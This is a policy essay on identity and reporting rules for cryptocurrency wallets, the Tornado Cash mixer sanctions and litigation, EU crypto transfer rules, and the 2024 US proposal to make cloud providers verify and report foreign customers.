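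The practical argument about unidentifiable recipients probably persuaded the Treasury. Unchained quoted an official of the Crypto Council for Innovation, another industry group, as saying there was a strong consensus that self-hosted wallets could not meet the same obligations as hosted ones, and that the Treasury had apparently come to agree. He had an interest in saying so, and the Treasury gave no detailed reasons. But his explanation is consistent with FinCEN's decision in January 2021 to give the identification duty a longer comment period. There is much less evidence that the constitutional arguments persuaded anyone.

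The head of the Blockchain Association called the result a team effort and thanked Coin Center, EFF and Fight for the Future. All three interests had wanted a delay, and nobody had tested their alliance by offering the exchanges a cheaper rule that still exposed their customers.

### Coin Center's suit over section 6050I

Less than a year after the proposal stalled, Congress extended section 6050I of the tax code to digital assets in the infrastructure law of November 2021. The section already required businesses to report anyone who paid them more than $10,000 in cash. Under the extended section, a business that receives a cryptocurrency payment above that amount must give the IRS the payer's name, address and taxpayer number on Form 8300. The 2020 proposal would have applied only when an exchange or bank took part, but section 6050I also covers payments made directly between self-hosted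 wallets.

Coin Center sued in federal court in Kentucky in June 2022, together with Dan Carman, Raymond Walsh and Walsh's company, Quiet Industries. Coin Center's *Complaint* (2022) asked the court to block the expanded duty. The plaintiffs made five claims:

- Reporting was an unreasonable search under the Fourth Amendment.
- It exposed their associations, contrary to the First Amendment.
- The law was too vague to follow.
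- It forced people to incriminate themselves.
- Congress had no constitutional power to impose it.

The trial judge dismissed the case in 2023 as premature, without ruling on the merits. On August 9, 2024, the federal appeals court for the Sixth Circuit partly reversed the dismissal in an opinion by Judge Karen Nelson Moore, *Carman, et al. v. Yellen, et al* (2024). Baker McKenzie's *US Appellate Court Directs Lower Court to Consider Some Constitutional Challenges* (2024) explains that the claim about Congress's powers was ready for a court as soon as the law passed, because the law would impose costs on at least one plaintiff however the IRS applied it. The court also let the Fourth and First Amendment claims proceed, but not the claims about vagueness and self-incrimination, which depended on details the IRS had yet to settle.

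The appeals court decided only that three claims deserved a hearing, and it sent them back to the lower court in Kentucky. Thomson Reuters' *Circuit Court Revives Crypto Reporting Legal Challenge* (2024) likewise describes the ruling as a finding that some claims were ripe for review. Some coverage, however, made it sound like a win on the merits. Courthouse News' *Appeals court reinstates crypto traders' claims against feds* opens by saying that the Treasury "could violate" traders' rights.

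The immediate stakes were lower than in 2022 because the IRS had suspended the duty. In January 2024 it announced that businesses need not count digital assets towards the $10,000 threshold until it issued regulations (Sidley, 2024). The suspension gave the courts less reason to act quickly.

If a court does reach the merits, the association claim looks like the strongest of the three. An advocacy group that accepts large donations in cryptocurrency would have to name its donors to the government, much as the charities did in *Bonta*. The Fourth Amendment claim is harder to judge. Under *Miller*, people lose Fourth Amendment protection for what they voluntarily tell a bank, but someone who pays from a self-hosted wallet tells the recipient's business nothing until the law requires it. However, *Shultz* allowed record-keeping partly because the bank was a party to the transaction, and the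 recipient of a payment is also a party.

### Europe's compromise

After two years of deliberation, the European Union adopted a regulation in 2023 on information accompanying transfers of funds and certain crypto-assets. It has applied since December 30, 2024. When a customer sends any amount of cryptocurrency to a self-hosted wallet, the exchange must record who is sending it, the recipient's name and the wallet address. For transfers above €1,000, the exchange must also assess whether the wallet belongs to its own customer. Under European Banking Authority guidelines, it can do so by, for example, having the customer send a tiny payment from the wallet or sign a message with the wallet's key.

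In the $12,000 example, a European exchange would record the friend's name but not her home address. It would find that the wallet wasn't its customer's, and might ask more questions if the payment looked risky. It would not report the payment to the authorities because of its size alone. European exchanges must collect data on far more transfers than FinCEN proposed to cover, but they keep it to themselves unless something is suspicious or an official asks for it. In American terms this is a recordkeeping rule, the kind the Supreme Court found easier to uphold in 1974.

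Stricter drafts came close to passing. In March 2022, two European Parliament committees voted to make exchanges verify who was behind a self-hosted wallet, whatever the size of the transfer, and notify the authorities when a customer received €1,000 or more from one. Coinbase's chief executive campaigned against the text, and negotiators dropped both requirements that June. A year later, the Parliament proposed to stop businesses from accepting more than €1,000 in cryptocurrency from customers they could not identify, but the final law omitted that limit too.

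The European Union's anti-money-laundering regulation of 2024 applies from July 10, 2027. It forbids banks and cryptocurrency firms from keeping anonymous accounts, or accounts that allow customers to hide their transactions with privacy coins such as Monero. The rule restricts firms from handling privacy coins for customers, though people often describe it as a ban on the coins themselves. The regulation's preamble exempts makers of wallet software or devices if they have no control over the money. Europeans will still be able to hold Monero in a self-hosted wallet, but will find it much harder to buy or sell any through a company.

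The contrast between the European and American outcomes counts against rushing a rule through. FinCEN tried to impose nearly every requirement under discussion in about two weeks, and none was adopted. European lawmakers dropped identity verification of strangers and automatic reports, but secured a duty to record names for transfers of every size.

### Digital identity and self-custody since 2025

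In January 2025, three days after returning to office, President Trump signed an executive order that made it federal policy to protect self-custody, meaning people's ability to hold cryptocurrency in their own wallets. This was a reversal from his first term, when the Treasury proposed the 2020 rule. In July 2025 a presidential working group recommended that Congress put the protection into law.

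The same month, Trump signed the GENIUS Act, which regulates stablecoins (cryptocurrencies designed to keep a steady value against the dollar). The Act's limits on who may issue and sell stablecoins don't apply to direct transfers between two people or to transactions through a self-hosted wallet. But the Act also required the Treasury to ask the public about new ways of detecting crime. The Treasury published its questions on August 18, 2025, and this time allowed sixty days for replies.

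One of its ideas about digital identity was that a smart contract might check that a user held a valid digital credential before carrying out a transaction. This would get around the problem Coin Center had raised in 2021, that a smart contract has no name or address for an exchange to record. The contract would reject transactions from any wallet whose owner had not already proved something about themselves to get a credential.

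The objections from 2021 apply to this design to different degrees. If the credential disclosed a name and linked it to a wallet address, it would create the exposure EFF described, for payments of any size. A privacy-preserving credential, which proves that someone has passed a check without revealing who they are, would answer much of that complaint, but it would not help people who cannot get a credential. A mandate would also require programmers to write the check into software they publish, which would invite the argument from *Bernstein* that code is speech. That argument would not apply to an exchange that added the check voluntarily.

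In Congress, protection for self-custody has advanced mostly as part of larger bills. Warren Davidson, an Ohio Republican, first introduced the Keep Your Coins Act in 2022. It would bar federal agencies from prohibiting or restricting people's use of self-hosted wallets for their own purposes. In July 2025 the House voted 294 to 134 to pass the CLARITY Act, a bill to regulate cryptocurrency markets. One provision would preserve Americans' right to keep their own wallets and pay one another directly. The Senate Agriculture Committee approved its own bill on cryptocurrency markets in January 2026, with only Republican votes.

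A right to hold a wallet and pay other people directly would prevent an outright ban. It might do little against a rule like FinCEN's, which left self-hosted wallets legal and placed every duty on banks and exchanges. Davidson's wording is broader because it covers restrictions as well as bans, but a judge would still have to decide whether requiring an exchange to ask for a recipient's home address restricts the recipient's use of her wallet or only the exchange's freedom to send her money.

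## Sanctions on cryptocurrency mixers, 2022 to 2025

In August 2022 the Treasury imposed sanctions that barred Americans from using Tornado Cash, a mixer that pools cryptocurrency from many users so that payments are hard to trace. Unlike an exchange, Tornado Cash has no company behind it that could check users' identities. The sanctions were not an identity requirement, but the Treasury objected that the mixer served anyone without finding out who they were.

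### How Tornado Cash worked

Tornado Cash runs mainly on Ethereum, a blockchain whose currency is ether (ETH). Suppose a woman wants to move 100 ETH from a wallet that others know is hers to a new one, without leaving a visible link between the two on the public ledger.

1. Her software picks two long random numbers and saves them as a secret note. From them it calculates a fingerprint, a code that nobody can work backwards to recover the numbers.
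2. She sends exactly 100 ETH and the fingerprint to a "pool", a smart contract that takes only deposits of that size. The contract adds the fingerprint to a public list.
3. She waits while other people pay into the same pool.
4. Her software uses the note to make a zero-knowledge proof. Anyone who checks this piece of data can be sure that she knows the numbers behind one of the fingerprints on the list, but can't tell which one.
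5. The contract checks the proof and pays 100 ETH to the new wallet.

The proof comes with a second code, calculated from only one of the two numbers, to stop her withdrawing twice. The contract records that code and rejects it if it appears again. An outsider can't match the code to her deposit without the note. She has to keep the note to herself, because everything she sends to the contract is public. Court papers wrongly describe it as a password that the user sends back to the mixer.

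A mixer's privacy comes from its other users. *Van Loon v. Department of the Treasury* (Willett 2024), the appeals opinion in the main lawsuit over the sanctions, illustrates that in a pool with one user, anyone could connect the deposit to the withdrawal. With five users an observer has to guess, and with thousands the guess is nearly worthless. The deposits also have to be equal, because otherwise an observer could match a deposit of 37.2 ETH to a withdrawal of 37.2 ETH.

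Fees could still expose a user. Every withdrawal costs a small network fee in ether, which a new wallet doesn't have. If the woman sent ether from her old wallet to cover the fee, she would create the link she was trying to avoid. Most users therefore went through a relayer, a third party who pays the fee and keeps part of the withdrawal. The relayer can't steal the rest, because the contract sends it only to the wallet the user chose.

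The developers uploaded the first contracts in 2019 and could initially change the pools. In 2020 they permanently gave up that power after a ceremony with more than 1,100 participants. Nobody can now alter, remove or switch off at least twenty of the contracts, including the pools. Owners of the TORN token may vote on optional features but have no power over the pools. Once the developers gave up control, nobody could have complied with a government order to add an identity check to a pool.

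### The Treasury's case

The Treasury's Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC) sanctioned Tornado Cash on August 8, 2022. According to the Treasury's press release, *U.S. Treasury Sanctions Notorious Virtual Currency Mixer Tornado Cash* (2022), criminals had laundered more than $7 billion through the mixer since 2019. Over $455 million of that came from the largest cryptocurrency theft then known. The thieves were the Lazarus Group, the North Korean hackers whose transfers had already worried FinCEN in 2020. Another $96 million came from the June 2022 theft from the Harmony Bridge, a service for moving money between blockchains, and at least $7.8 million came from a theft six days before the announcement. Brian Nelson, the under secretary responsible for sanctions, said Tornado Cash had "repeatedly failed to impose effective controls" against laundering.

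The three named thefts come to about $559 million, or 8 percent of the $7 billion. The $7 billion was roughly everything that had ever gone through the mixer. Elliptic, a firm that traces cryptocurrency, estimated that about $1.5 billion of it was criminal. The Treasury's more careful opponents didn't deny that the mixer had been used to launder a great deal of stolen money. EFF wrote that it had no reason to doubt the laundering claim, which it called "legitimately serious".

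In November 2022, OFAC replaced the listing with one that added a further ground, support for North Korea's government. Its investigators had followed part of the money from a theft of more than $600 million, according to the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Texas in *Van Loon v. Department of Treasury* (2023). The thieves' main address sent 2,001 ETH to a second address, which paid 2,000 of it into Tornado Cash in batches of 100. Willett reports that more than 65 percent of North Korea's stolen cryptocurrency went through mixers in 2021, up from 21 percent in 2019, and that the country spends the proceeds on nuclear weapons and missiles.

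The Treasury acted under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977, which lets the president freeze foreigners' property during a declared emergency. It therefore didn't have to publish a draft for public comment, unlike FinCEN with its wallet rule. Once the listing took effect, Americans could not legally send money through Tornado Cash for any purpose, and those with ether already in a pool needed a licence to take it out.

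### Matthew Green's copy of the code

The first people affected included programmers who had not laundered any money. GitHub, a Microsoft-owned site for sharing code, removed the Tornado Cash source code and suspended the main developers' accounts. Dutch authorities arrested one of the developers, Alexey Pertsev, within days.

Matthew Green, a computer scientist at Johns Hopkins University, had used the code to teach students about privacy technology. He posted a copy on GitHub, and EFF took him on as a client. EFF argued, as it had in *Bernstein*, that source code is speech. A ban on publishing code with a particular function, such as hiding who paid whom, would therefore restrict speech based on its content, and the government would have to show that the ban was narrowly tailored to a compelling interest. EFF thought the government would fail that test because the program would keep running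 on Ethereum whether or not Green posted the code, so suppressing his copy would not stop thieves from using it.

EFF also complained that it was unclear what the Treasury had banned. The name "Tornado Cash" referred to a source-code project, a running program, a website and perhaps a group of people. EFF wrote to OFAC on Green's behalf to ask for clarification.

On September 13, five weeks after the sanctions, OFAC published guidance that Americans could copy the code, post it online, discuss it, teach it and print it in textbooks, "absent additional facts", but could not use it to move money. EFF's *Update Tornado Cash* (2023) says the agency never replied substantively to EFF's letter, but that the guidance made legal action against Green very unlikely. EFF still wanted to know whether a programmer could improve the code or build part of it into another mixer, and which "additional facts"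 would make teaching it a crime. Fight for the Future's *Treasury's Tornado Cash clarifications aren't good enough* (2022) also called the guidance welcome but inadequate.

This was the quickest success any of the groups had against the sanctions, and the Treasury gave up very little. OFAC wanted to stop transactions, and it could let a professor publish code without unblocking any addresses. EFF had framed its request so that the agency could grant it. In a later brief for the Texas lawsuit, EFF again said that OFAC could have limited the ban to transactions from the start, but Coinbase and Coin Center wanted the ban on transactions struck down.

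### The lawsuits in Texas and Florida

Joseph Van Loon and five other users of Tornado Cash sued in Texas on September 8, 2022. Coinbase reportedly paid for the case (Baker McKenzie, *Price of TORN Token Quintuples After Fifth Circuit Reverses Lower Court*, 2024). Coinbase had a commercial interest in keeping Ethereum's software open to Americans, but the plaintiffs had good reasons of their own to want access to Tornado Cash. Tyler Almeida had used it to donate to Ukraine's war effort because he feared that Russian hackers would trace the donation to him. Kevin Vitale had started using it after someone connected his cryptocurrency to his home address.

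Coin Center, David Hoffman, co-founder of the cryptocurrency media company Bankless, and others sued in Florida that October, according to Blockworks' *Tornado Cash plaintiffs seek appeals after federal court losses*. The Blockchain Association (2023) filed supporting briefs, arguing that OFAC had never before sanctioned software instead of the people behind it.

Both cases depended mainly on the wording of the 1977 Act, which covers "property" in which a foreign country or national has "any interest". The plaintiffs argued that Tornado Cash was not a person or organisation, that a contract nobody controls is not property, and that even if the contracts were property, Tornado Cash had no interest in them.

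Judge Robert Pitman rejected all three arguments in Texas on August 17, 2023. He found that Tornado Cash was an association because its founders, its developers and the voting body of TORN holders had combined for a common purpose. They had advertised jobs and kept a fund to pay contributors. He found that the smart contracts were property because he considered them a kind of contract, and OFAC's regulations define property to include "contracts of any nature whatsoever". He compared them to a vending machine, which also makes a standing offer and needs no human to complete the sale. He found that Tornado Cash had an interest in them because about 84 percent of transactions went through relayers, and those transactions earned fees for the voting body.

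The constitutional claims also failed. Pitman agreed that the First Amendment protects donations to a cause, but held that it does not protect a right to make them through a particular service. Almeida's sworn statement didn't help, since he did not say that he had stopped donating or couldn't donate another way. Pitman also held that developers may analyse the code and teach it but "simply cannot execute it" to make transactions. EFF was disappointed that he had skipped a full First Amendment analysis, but thought his comments on the code should reassure anxious programmers.

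Judge T. Kent Wetherell ruled for the Treasury in Florida on October 30. *Government Blocking of "Tornado Cash" Cryptocurrency-Related Service Was Legal*, a post on the law blog The Volokh Conspiracy, reproduces his answer to Coin Center's freedom-of-association claim. He wrote that in *Bonta* and similar cases, governments had forced groups to reveal their donors or members, whereas the sanctions forced nobody to reveal anything. He added that people could still give anonymously by other means, and that one plaintiff had described Tornado Cash as part of "his regular rotation of privacy tools".

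That distinction weakens the case for a constitutional right to a particular privacy tool, but it somewhat helps opponents of identity requirements. A rule that makes firms collect names does compel disclosure, as California's donor rule did. Wetherell's point about other anonymous ways to give would also be much weaker if the government required identification for all of them.

### What counts as property

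On appeal, the Texas plaintiffs dropped their constitutional claims and pursued only their statutory claims. The Supreme Court helped them in June 2024, when it held in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* that judges must decide what a statute means without deferring to the agency that enforces it. Pitman had given OFAC's interpretation even more deference than agencies usually got.

On November 26, 2024, a three-judge panel of the federal appeals court for the Fifth Circuit ruled against the Treasury. Writing for the court, Judge Willett used dictionaries from around the time of the 1977 Act to conclude that property must be capable of being owned. He reasoned that nobody can own the Tornado Cash pools because nobody can keep others out of them, and even the sanctions had not stopped the North Koreans from withdrawing their money.

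OFAC cited its own broad definition of property, but Willett thought that everything listed in it could be owned too. He reasoned that the pools were not contracts, because a contract needs at least two parties and a user of the pools deals only with code. They also differed from a vending machine, whose owner can unplug it, because the developers could not shut them down. He said the pools were not a "service" either, because a service involves human effort, and called them tools that people use to provide one. He also saw no evidence that foreigners had collected the relayer fees Pitman had relied on.

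The holding covers only the contracts that nobody can change, not the parts that people still control, such as the register of relayers. Willett took no position on whether Tornado Cash is an "entity" that OFAC can sanction, or on whether it has an interest in the pools. He also did not find a right to financial privacy. He accepted that putting uncontrollable technology beyond OFAC's reach has "real-world downsides" and said that fixing the statute was Congress's job. A short amendment adding software to the things a president may block would undo the ruling's effect and remove any protection it gives to ownerless AI software.

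Coinbase's chief legal officer, Paul Grewal, nevertheless said "Privacy wins". Investors also seemed to see the outcome as a win. TORN had traded at about $2 or less for most of the year, and Baker McKenzie reports that its price quintupled.

### Delisting and the end of the Florida case

The ruling bound judges in only three states, and Wetherell's decision for the Treasury still stood in Florida. The government could have asked the Supreme Court to review the Texas case or asked Congress to amend the Act. Instead, President Trump's second administration, which had promised to protect people's use of cryptocurrency, removed Tornado Cash from the blacklist on March 21, 2025. According to Steptoe's *Weekly Sanctions Update* (2025), the Treasury attributed the decision to its own review of "novel legal and policy issues" and said it remained deeply concerned about North Korean theft.

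The same day, the U.S. Department of Justice told Pitman in its *Notice* (2025) that the case was now moot. If he had agreed, there would have been no judgment against the government, and OFAC could have made the same listing again. The users objected, and in late April Pitman granted their request to bar the government from sanctioning Tornado Cash again, DL News reported in *Tornado Cash prevails in court as judge bars new sanctions*. The government chose not to appeal, and the judgment became final in June, according to *TORN Spikes 5%*, a repost of a trade-press report.

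Coin Center's appeal was still pending before the Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Florida, when both sides asked the court to end it. On July 3, 2025, the judges vacated Wetherell's decision and told him to dismiss the case, according to CryptoSlate's *US Court vacates Tornado Cash sanctions ruling, orders Florida case dismissal*. His First Amendment reasoning therefore no longer has legal force, though another judge may still find it persuasive. Pitman's First Amendment reasoning never went before an appeals court. After nearly three years of litigation, no appellate judge had decided whether Americans have a constitutional right to use a mixer, or how far the right to publish code extends to people who run it.

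The users' victory also left prosecutors free to pursue the people behind a mixer, as Money Laundering News' *Fifth Circuit Rejects OFAC Designation of Tornado Cash Immutable Smart Contracts* (2024) pointed out. In 2025, a New York jury convicted Tornado Cash co-founder Roman Storm on a money-transmitting charge but could not agree on the laundering and sanctions charges. He is still seeking an acquittal, according to The Block's *Tornado Cash developer Roman Storm's retrial pushed back to April 2027* (2026).

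### Hamas and the proposals of October 2023

Wetherell had ruled three weeks after Hamas attacked Israel on October 7, 2023. During those weeks, politicians and regulators pressed for new controls on cryptocurrency. This was a small test of how a sudden crisis affects support for such measures.

On October 10, the Wall Street Journal reported that wallets Israel had linked to Palestinian Islamic Jihad, an ally of Hamas, had received as much as $93 million in cryptocurrency between August 2021 and June 2023. Wallets connected to Hamas had received about $41 million over a similar period. A week later, Senator Elizabeth Warren, a Massachusetts Democrat, and about a hundred other members of Congress cited these figures in a letter asking the administration what it planned to do.

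The figures were unreliable because they counted all the money that had passed through the listed wallets, some of which probably belonged to brokers with many other customers. Chainalysis, another tracing firm, gave the example of a broker's wallet that had taken in about $82 million, of which only some $450,000 had gone to a wallet with known terrorist links. Elliptic, whose data was used for the $93 million figure, said there was no evidence that cryptocurrency fundraising had brought Hamas anything close to the reported sums. The most prominent appeal since the attack had raised $21,000. The Journal corrected its article before the end of the month. The Treasury had made much the same mistake with its $7 billion figure for Tornado Cash, which treated all the money sent through the mixer as criminal.

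Hamas did use cryptocurrency, but in April 2023 its armed wing told supporters to stop sending bitcoin, for their own safety, because investigators could follow donations on the public ledger. In February 2024, Nelson told a House committee that terrorists still preferred traditional financial services.

FinCEN published its mixing proposal on October 19, while the original figures were still circulating, and named Hamas among the users of mixers. The proposal relied on section 311 of the USA PATRIOT Act, which lets the Treasury impose special duties on types of transaction it considers a primary money-laundering concern. Banks and exchanges would have had 30 days to report any transaction they had reason to suspect involved mixing with a foreign connection. The report would have included the customer's name, address, date of birth and identification number, the wallet addresses and the transaction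 hash. Unlike the 2020 wallet rule, the proposal had no minimum amount.

If the woman in the earlier example had sent her 100 ETH from the new wallet to an exchange, the exchange would probably have had to report her by name, which would have undone the mixing as far as the government was concerned. FinCEN also defined mixing broadly enough to include passing money through a series of single-use addresses. Ordinary wallets often use such addresses, so customers who had never heard of Tornado Cash might have been named in money-laundering reports.

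Warren had introduced her bill, the Digital Asset Anti-Money Laundering Act, twice before the crisis, in December 2022 with Roger Marshall, a Kansas Republican, and again in July 2023. It would have extended banks' duties, including KYC checks, to wallet providers and to the people who validate transactions on a blockchain. It would also have ordered FinCEN to finish the 2020 wallet rule and barred financial institutions from dealing with mixers. Coin Center called it unconstitutional. The attack gave Warren a much stronger argument for the bill, and about twenty senators supported it by the end of 2023.

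Neither measure took effect. Marshall withdrew his support in July 2024, and the bill expired in January 2025 without a committee vote. FinCEN also dropped its proposal. According to Crowdfund Insider, the agency cited warnings that the rule could discourage lawful uses of privacy tools and impose a heavy reporting burden on banks and other firms. These were also the main objections to the 1998 bank rule.

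In 2001, Congress passed a far larger law just over six weeks after the September 11 attacks. The attack of October 2023 took place abroad, so American legislators were under less pressure to act. FinCEN also allowed about ninety days for comments, and tracing firms had discredited the most alarming figures within three weeks, which was possible because the ledger is public. A similar claim about cash would have taken longer to check. Cryptocurrency companies then spent well over $100 million on the 2024 congressional elections, and the president who took office in January 2025 had campaigned as their ally. Section 311 is still in force, so a future Treasury could propose the same reporting duty again without new powers from Congress.

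## Identification of cloud customers, 2021 to 2026

On January 19, 2021, the last full day of his first term, President Trump signed Executive Order 13984, which told the Commerce Department to write rules requiring American cloud providers to verify their foreign customers' identities. Hackers linked to Russia had recently broken into American government networks, partly by hijacking Microsoft's cloud services, according to *Know-Your-Customer Is Coming for the Cloud* (Allison and Triolo, 2024). Officials complained that a hacker could rent an American server, attack someone from it and move to another before investigators found out who was paying. Some hackers rented through foreign resellers, who might keep no record of their customers.

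Commerce asked for comments that September and received 21, compared with more than 250,000 for the bank rule of 1998. Many of the 21 favoured record-keeping, according to *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024), the draft rule later issued by the Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs export controls for Commerce. The Motion Picture Association argued that web hosting and domain registration should count as cloud services, according to the Internet Infrastructure Coalition (2024), a trade group for web hosts and data centres. Film studios have long wanted to know who runs pirate sites, so records kept to catch hackers would have been useful to them too.

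Cloud companies resisted, and the effort stalled early in the Biden administration. Biden revived it in October 2023 with Executive Order 14110 on artificial intelligence, which extended identity checks to the customers of foreign resellers and added a duty to report foreigners who trained powerful AI models. By then the government had a second motive. It had barred Nvidia from selling its best AI chips to Chinese companies, but those companies could still rent the chips through the cloud.

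### What the 2024 proposal required

The Commerce Department published its draft rule on January 29, 2024, and allowed three months for comments. The draft covered every American company that rented out processing, storage or networks on which customers could run their own software, including those that only resold someone else's servers. It applied to free trials but not to foreign subsidiaries of American companies. However, a provider would have had to drop any foreign reseller that failed to run its own identity checks.

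AGORA, a database of AI laws and policies, reproduces the text in its entry *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*. Commerce borrowed the term "customer identification program" and the "reasonable belief" standard from the bank rules but changed most of the details.

| | Bank rules of 2003 | Cloud proposal of 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Whose identity the firm verifies | Every new customer | Foreign customers, and foreigners who control a customer or own at least 25 percent of it |
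| Compulsory data | Name, date of birth, address, identification number | Name, address, payment details, email, phone number, internet (IP) addresses with the time of each access |
| How long the firm keeps it | Five years after the account closes | Two years after the account closes or the customer last uses it |
| Routine reports to the government | Large cash transactions and suspicious activity, under separate rules | Foreigners training large AI models |

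Commerce left out identification numbers because commenters had persuaded it that checking them would be too burdensome, but it asked for other information that banks don't have to collect. A newspaper in Nairobi that rented an American server to hold leaked documents would have given its details once, and the provider would then have logged the IP address and time of each visit to the account. Because an IP address often reveals roughly where someone is, after a few years the log could show when the paper's staff worked and from which cities. The provider would have kept the details and the log until two years after the paper stopped using the server.

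The draft rule would have exempted an account once the provider had established that the customer and all its owners were "U.S. persons". Because a foreign hacker could falsely claim to be American, the draft required "reasonable due diligence" on anyone who made that claim. *Comments to the Department of Commerce Regarding the Use of US IaaS*, from the technology think tank ITIF, pointed out that providers could not tell foreigners from Americans unless Americans proved their identity too. Banks don't have this problem because they check every customer.

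The reporting duty would have applied to far fewer customers. A provider would have had 15 days to tell Commerce if it knew or had reason to believe that a foreigner was using its computers to train a large AI model "with potential capabilities that could be used" in hacking. The report would have included everything in the table, plus the amount of computing used, the start and end dates, the type of chip and any theft of the customer's models in the past four years. Commerce had not decided how large a model had to be and planned to publish the technical conditions later. Its definitions covered models that could escape human control through deception.

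The International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977, which the Treasury had used against Tornado Cash, set the penalties. A company could have paid $250,000 or more for each violation, and a person who wilfully broke the rule could have gone to prison for up to 20 years. To avoid these penalties, a cautious provider would probably have collected more customer information than the draft rule required.

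### CDT and the Stored Communications Act

The Center for Democracy & Technology (2024) made the most developed civil-liberties argument. Its comment listed as its contact Gregory Nojeim, a lawyer who had testified against the bank rule for the ACLU in 1999. The ACLU had wanted that rule withdrawn and the law behind it repealed. CDT supported the aim of keeping foreign hackers off American servers but asked Commerce to pursue it differently.

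Its main legal argument relied on the Stored Communications Act of 1986. The Act covers companies that offer the public computer storage or processing, which includes most cloud providers. It generally forbids them to give the government a customer's records without a subpoena, court order or warrant. Officials can get a name, address and payment details with a subpoena, but they may need a court order for a log of IP addresses. The draft rule would have required providers to send all of this to Commerce without any legal process, so they could not have obeyed both the rule and the Act.

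CDT rejected several possible legal justifications for the disclosures. The 1977 law gives the president broad powers over foreign transactions, but CDT argued that a general power does not override a detailed statute on customer records. The Act allows disclosure when a customer consents, but these customers had not consented. It also allows disclosure in an emergency, but that means an imminent risk of death or serious injury, and the "national emergency" over foreign hacking had been in force since 2015. Two former officials had made the same legal argument in Lawfare the week before. One had been the top lawyer for the director of national intelligence, and the other had prosecuted computer crime and later handled police requests at Google. Their backgrounds made it hard to dismiss the argument as hostility to law enforcement.

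The Stored Communications Act gives cloud customers privacy protection that the Constitution probably does not. Under *Miller*, people have little Fourth Amendment protection for account details they hand to a company, and foreigners living abroad generally have none. Congress responded to *Miller* in 1978 with a privacy statute for bank customers, but that statute exempts any report that a federal law or regulation requires. The Stored Communications Act has no exemption that broad, so the Commerce Department could not simply copy the banks' system of automatic reports without new legislation.

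Still, the argument has limits that matter for any future rule. Congress could add an exemption to the Act in a single sentence. The Act restricts what providers disclose to the government, so it does not stop the government from requiring them to collect and keep identity records, as CDT acknowledged. And if runaway AI systems were endangering lives, its emergency exception would allow, but not require, a provider to hand over relevant records without a subpoena.

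CDT also thought the reporting duty would cover far too many models. Commerce's list of hacking-related uses included spreading misinformation and tricking people into revealing passwords, and almost any program that writes text or makes images could help with those. A foreigner who rented enough computing power to train any large model might therefore be reported to the government. CDT asked Commerce to drop the duty, limit it to companies not covered by the 1986 Act, or explain how the duty could coexist with the Act. Officials who suspected a particular customer could get a subpoena.

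Its remaining objections concerned the records that providers would keep. It warned that only a passport, a green card and possibly a birth certificate could prove American status, since foreign visitors can also get driver's licences. This overstated the problem, because the draft defined a U.S. person to include anyone located in the United States, whatever their nationality. But providers would have struggled to confirm where online customers were, and a passport would often have been the safest document to request. Providers would then have kept copies in case of an audit, exposing journalists, dissidents and businesspeople who often travel abroad, among others.

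CDT asked Commerce to say what evidence would suffice and to require providers to destroy an American's documents promptly after checking them. The government would have lost little, since providers could record that they had made the check, much as banks may keep a description of a driver's licence instead of a copy. For foreigners, CDT wanted providers to keep less data for a shorter time. It called keeping data for two years disproportionate when nearly all the people in the files would have done nothing wrong, and warned that the files would attract the hackers the rule was meant to stop. Customers who disliked the rule might also move to foreign providers with worse security.

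These requests would have kept a customer identification program. CDT was trying to replace a rule that required both record-keeping and reporting with a narrower one that required only record-keeping, roughly as European lawmakers had done with self-hosted wallets the year before.

### What other opponents wanted

The Global Network Initiative raised the same conflict with the 1986 Act in its *GNI Comment on BIS Proposal Regarding Infrastructure as a Service* (2024), but was more hostile to the whole idea of identifying customers. It questioned whether collecting personal information was necessary for cybersecurity at all. It expected governments to demand the stored data and hackers to steal it, and feared for civil-society organisations and marginalised people around the world.

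CCIA, a trade association whose members include Amazon and Google, argued that American providers and their resellers would hold identity records on customers in many countries, and that some of those countries might order the companies to hand the records over. Other countries might copy the rule and use it to find dissidents, journalists and human-rights workers. CCIA has commercial reasons to say this, but the objection is serious. Better security would not solve the problem, because a court in a country where a company does business could still order it to decrypt its files.

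The trade groups also argued that identity checks would cost a lot and catch few hackers. The Internet Infrastructure Coalition disputed Commerce's estimate that a check would take 20 minutes and cost $39, citing a survey in which banks put the cost of a KYC review at between $500 and $4,500. That comparison is weak because the survey came from Fenergo, which sells software for these reviews, and because a bank's full review covers a client's risk as well as its identity. The Coalition was more convincing about scope. Commerce's draft counted proxy services, which relay a customer's internet traffic, as cloud services, and the Coalition worried that Commerce would extend this to the virtual private networks people use for privacy. It thought a broad reading could cover blogging platforms too.

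The trade groups could cite the government's own advisers on whether the checks would work. In September 2023 the president's National Security Telecommunications Advisory Committee had concluded that the checks in Trump's order were unlikely to reduce abuse by foreign hackers, and warned that they would enlarge the market for stolen identities. Executives from telecommunications and technology companies sit on the committee, so it was not neutral about a rule that would bind such companies, but its reasoning about skilled hackers is hard to fault. CCIA gave the example of Volt Typhoon, a Chinese hacking group that took over other people's routers and cameras and did not need to open an account. The checks might have done more against careless criminals, and the records could have helped investigators afterwards, but the trade groups said little about either.

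Voci (2024), writing for the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, argued that police asking for a customer's address would be much too late to prevent the damage from an attack. Voci cited figures from the security company CrowdStrike showing that hackers who had broken into a system took an average of 62 minutes to spread to other parts of it, and that the fastest took two minutes. Voci also noted that banks in many countries follow common identification standards, whereas foreign cloud providers generally don't check identity, so hackers could use those providers instead.

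Trade groups and civil-liberties groups both objected to the draft, but several of the changes the companies wanted would have done little for privacy. Voci proposed that if Commerce insisted on identity checks, it should apply them only to customers from "countries of concern", or at least exempt allies. That would have protected American sales in Europe, but it would also have concentrated the checks on people in places such as China and Iran, where dissidents have the most to fear from a leaked file.

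The companies' preferred alternative would have replaced identity checks with closer monitoring of customers. The draft let Commerce exempt a provider from the checks if it ran an approved program to detect and prevent abuse. CCIA and the Chamber wanted this to become the main approach, with clear standards and protection against sudden withdrawal of the exemption. Under such a program, a provider would look for suspicious behaviour, monitor the accounts concerned and perhaps notify the police. Commerce would also have considered how far the provider cooperated voluntarily with investigators. In 1999, this kind of monitoring had angered the public far more than the collection of names. An exempt provider would still have had to report foreigners training AI models, so the exemption did not resolve the legal conflict either.

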